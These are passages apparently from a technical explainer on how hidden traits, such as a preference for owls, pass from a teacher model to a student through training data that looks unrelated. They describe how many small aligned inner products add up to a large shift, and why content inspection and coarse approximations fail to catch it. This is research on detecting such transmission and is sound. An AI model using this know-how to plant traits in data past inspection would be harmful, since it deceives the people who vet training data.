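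Precision is another obstacle, because errors in the overlaps add up just as the overlaps do. With 25,000 examples and coefficients of size 1, an error of 0.0001 in every inner product could change the predicted shift in log odds by 2.5, slightly more than the whole shift behind the rise in owl answers. A low-rank approximation accurate enough to describe a model's general behaviour may therefore be far too coarse to bound the shift.

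Texts that have nothing in common to a reader can be closely related in a model's table of log probabilities, so judging by subject matter doesn't solve the problem. Golowich and colleagues generated coherent continuations of a prompt by combining a model's outputs on nonsensical prompts. Over 15 tokens, the result was closer to the model's own predictions than an earlier pretraining checkpoint's predictions were.

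Random directions in 10,000 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, but their small inner products can still add up to a large shift over thousands of examples. When the signs are random, the inner products usually cancel enough to prevent this. A shared source, such as a teacher's instruction, can give them the same sign without making any single example look suspicious.
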